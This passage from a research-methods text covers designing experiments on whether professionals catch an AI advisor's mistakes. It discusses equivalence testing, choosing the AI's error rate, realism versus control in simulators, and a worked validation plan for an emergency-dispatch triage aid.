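Yang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation of Students' Learning Effects*, had 16 students use Rancor in four sessions about two weeks apart. The students made 23.6 errors per 1,000 tasks in the first session, then 12.5, 7.5 and 6.7. Operators in an earlier experiment made 5.9. The researchers report no significant difference between students and operators from the second session onwards and conclude that the students reached a similar level of accuracy. But in the second session, the students' error rate was still more than twice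 the operators' rate.

The final rate of 6.7 is much more encouraging, but it still needs a different test. In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The two groups count as equivalent only if the data rule out any difference larger than that margin in either direction. With a difference d, a standard error SE and a margin Δ, the requirement for groups of this size is roughly

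−Δ < d − 1.7 × SE and d + 1.7 × SE < Δ.

This checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin, which is equivalent to running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.

Suppose the researchers had chosen a margin of two errors per 1,000 tasks. The students' second session would fail because the observed difference is 6.6. In the fourth session, the difference is 0.8. With an invented standard error of 2, the interval would run from −2.6 to 4.2, and the result would be inconclusive. With a standard error of 0.5, the interval would run from about 0 to 1.6, and the researchers could call the groups equivalent. Reducing the standard error from 2 to 0.5 takes about 16 times as many participants, so showing that two groups are alike can require far more participants than finding a large difference between them.

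Researchers have to base the equivalence margin on the study's purpose and set it before they see the data. In the 2022 comparison, students and operators differed by three errors per 1,000 tasks. A margin of six would have let the researchers call the groups equivalent despite a difference they considered real.

An equivalence test can mislead if it averages across situations that should be compared separately. In 2021, Yang and colleagues reported no difference in operators' workload between Rancor and the CNS (p = .970), with average ratings of about 3.1 on both simulators. But in normal scenarios, workload was 3.20 on Rancor and 2.25 on the CNS, and when something went wrong, it was 3.03 on Rancor and 4.00 on the CNS. Both differences were significant, but they cancelled out in the overall averages. With enough operators, an equivalence test of those averages would have confirmed that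 workload was the same on both simulators, even though it differed in both kinds of scenario. Researchers should therefore test equivalence separately in each situation their conclusion covers.

### How often the AI should be wrong

Researchers also have to trade off realism against precision when they choose the AI's error rate. Suppose 30 professionals judge 50 cases each. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, each person sees one wrong recommendation, for a total of only 30 in the study. An error rate of 20% would raise this to ten per person and 300 in total.

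If people follow 30% of the wrong recommendations, the first design estimates that share with a 95% margin of about 16 percentage points either way. With 300 independent answers, the margin would shrink to about five points. But ten answers from one person are not independent, since some people check everything and others hardly check at all. The effective number of answers is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

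where N is the total number of answers, m is the number per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. If ρ is 0.2, the 300 answers are worth about 107, and the margin is about nine points. The second design is still much more precise, though not as much as the tenfold increase suggests. It also says something about individuals, whose score in the first design can only be 0% or 100%.

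The first design gets worse if the researchers use a working model and don't control which cases contain its mistakes. At an error rate of 2%, each professional has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no mistakes in 50 cases, so about 11 of the 30 would provide no data on wrong advice.

The second design may change the trust it is supposed to measure. A professional who is right 90% of the time should defer to an AI that is right 98% of the time unless there is a specific reason not to, but should be much more reluctant to defer to one that is right 80% of the time. If participants reject most of the wrong advice at a 20% error rate, it may be only because they have learned that this AI is unreliable. The effect will also differ between people. Unless participants are told the right answers, they learn about the AI's mistakes mainly by catching them, so a high error rate makes careful people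 warier but may leave careless ones as trusting as before.

#### More cases, later errors or several rates

Researchers can keep the error rate at 2% and add cases, but each professional would then need 500 cases to see ten wrong recommendations. That would take about 24 hours at the pace of the laptop study of intensive care doctors, and about 83 hours at the pace of the mock ward. Recruiting 300 professionals for 50 cases each would also produce 300 wrong recommendations, one per professional. This is better for estimating how a whole profession behaves, if researchers can find that many people.

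Researchers can also place the errors late in the session. If the first 40 cases contain only correct advice and the last ten contain three mistakes, the 30 professionals see 90 wrong recommendations in total, even though only 6% of the advice is wrong. When each person sees the first mistake, no earlier error has reduced their trust, so researchers should report responses to it separately from responses to later mistakes. People also check less carefully when they are tired, so giving a few participants the same mistake early in the session would help to separate the effects of fatigue and trust.

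A third option is to give different groups different error rates. Suppose every participant receives the same wrong recommendation in case 45, but half have seen no errors before it and half have seen nine. Apart from chance, any difference in how often the two groups follow it comes from the AI's record. If the difference is small, results from a high error rate may also apply to a more accurate AI. Researchers would need an equivalence test to show that the difference is small, and 30 people are far too few for that. Even an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 30% in the share who follow the advice would require about 42 people in each group.

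For most studies of professionals, placing errors late seems the best compromise. It requires no extra participants and interferes least with the trust that people build in a mostly reliable system. The similar problem of choosing how many mammograms should show cancer is harder to solve this way, because radiologists start forming expectations with the first image.

### Must realism and experimental control conflict?

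Many researchers assume that more realism means less experimental control, and there is good evidence for this. In an hour, a doctor made about 21 decisions on a laptop but only six in the mock ward. When the drone researchers replaced a script with a working AI pilot, different messages led to different missions, and the pilot sometimes stopped interacting. The researchers who studied robots in tunnels kept events identical for everyone, but only by ending each session as soon as the participant intervened.

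Controlled experiments are harder to run on full-scope nuclear simulators. The Korean data from digital control rooms come from 165 regular training sessions over three years, covering 20 scenarios with five to 12 runs each. Because the crews were there to train, researchers could not freely change one factor and repeat the session. A planned experiment with the simpler Rancor simulator produced 240 runs from 40 people.

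The opposing view is that only some features need to be realistic, and that researchers can usually reproduce those without losing experimental control. Mammogram experiments show every reader the same authentic images, and adding a woman's earlier images makes the task more realistic while keeping it the same for every reader. In the mock ward, the researchers gave some doctors safe advice about a patient and others unsafe advice about the same patient, while the monitor, chart and scripted nurse stayed the same. The Boston researchers put test cases into real clinical work and later showed the same cases in a laboratory. This took them nine months, but they could still compare the same cases across the two settings.

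The second view is right about single decisions. When researchers study whether doctors accept a wrong dose, everything up to that decision can be both realistic and identical for every doctor. Realism and identical conditions do conflict when researchers study human control over time, because a person who can direct, correct or stop the AI changes what happens next. Two operators who intervene at different moments will soon face different situations, and researchers can prevent this only by taking away the control they want to study.

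Researchers can reduce this conflict by holding the rules constant instead of the events. Every crew could start with the same map and the same AI, and lose contact with the AI in the twelfth minute. Later events would vary, but the researchers could still compare how long each crew took to notice and recover. They would need more crews than in a fully scripted study, because some crews would be in a worse position than others when contact was lost.

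The second view also depends on researchers knowing which features matter. In the nuclear case, someone who believed that control-room errors come from misreading gauges and turning the wrong valve would have considered Rancor realistic in every feature that mattered, and would have missed the errors that crews make when they talk to each other. Asking professionals and watching real work help, but sometimes researchers can find what is missing only by comparing their simulation with a fuller one. A few sessions in an expensive simulator may therefore be most useful for checking a cheaper one, which the researchers then use for the main experiment.

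### Validating a task for an emergency dispatcher

Suppose an ambulance service is considering an AI system that listens to emergency calls and suggests how urgent each one is. Researchers want to know whether dispatchers would notice when the system rates a call as less urgent than it is. The numbers in this example are invented, but researchers could follow the same steps for other tasks.

The researchers begin by writing down the conclusion they hope to support: "Experienced dispatchers on a busy shift correct at least 80% of the calls that this system wrongly ranks as non-urgent, before the caller hangs up." This sentence specifies the people, the system, the situation and the behaviour. It does not mention whether dispatchers feel responsible, so the researchers don't need to measure that and can't draw conclusions about it later.

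Next, researchers identify which features the simulation must have for the conclusion to hold. They choose a check for each feature and decide in advance what result would count as failure.

| Feature the conclusion depends on | Check | Failure criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The calls contain enough information to judge urgency | Ten outside dispatchers rank the calls without the AI | Fewer than eight rank an urgent call correctly |
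| The AI's mistakes are typical of this system | Compare the chosen mistakes with all its known mistakes on past calls | The share of any type differs by more than ten percentage points |
| The workload is realistic | Compare the time per call with the service's records | The 90% interval for the difference extends beyond 20% |
| Dispatchers can do what they would normally do | Ask them after a full session what they would have done but could not | Two of ten name a missing action that would have changed a ranking |
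| Trust in the AI does not collapse during the session | Compare how often they accept correct advice early and late | Acceptance falls by more than ten percentage points |
| A logged correction really is a rejection of the advice | Two people review recordings of the corrections | More than one in ten had another cause |

None of these checks includes an overall realism score, because a score like the triage study's 76 out of 100 would not show which feature had failed. The interview can follow the steps suggested for the firefighting robots.

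For the main study, the researchers plan to have 40 dispatchers handle 60 calls each over two sessions. The AI is wrong about three of each dispatcher's calls, or 5%, and the first mistake comes after 25 correct recommendations. If dispatchers correct 80% of the 120 wrong recommendations, and answers from the same person correlate at 0.2, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points. A result of 80% would not establish that the true share is at least 80%. The researchers would need to observe about 88%, recruit more people, or make a weaker claim.

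In the pilot, ten dispatchers complete the whole task with the AI. If their average times per call vary by about 15%, the 90% interval will extend about nine percentage points on either side of the observed average. That average therefore has to be within about 11% of the service's records to pass the workload check. Suppose the dispatchers are 35% faster than the records because nobody has to type in an address. Suppose also that three of them say they would have rung one caller back after the line went dead, which the simulation did not allow.

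The researchers add the address form and an actor who answers when a dispatcher calls back. They then repeat the pilot with ten new dispatchers, since the first ten know where the mistakes are. They repeat all the checks, because a slower task may also change how closely people examine the AI's advice. If the time per call still fails its check, they can revise the task again or limit the conclusion to quieter shifts.

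The final report should list every check, including those that failed, and describe what the researchers changed. It should also list what they have not tested. These dispatchers knew that no caller could die. They used the system for only a few hours, so the study can't show whether they would check it as carefully after a year. It also doesn't cover the next version of the AI, newly trained dispatchers, or kinds of call missing from the sample. If the service later introduces the system, researchers could review a random sample of the calls it ranked as non-urgent and find the ones it got wrong. They could then compare how often dispatchers corrected those errors with the rate in the simulation.
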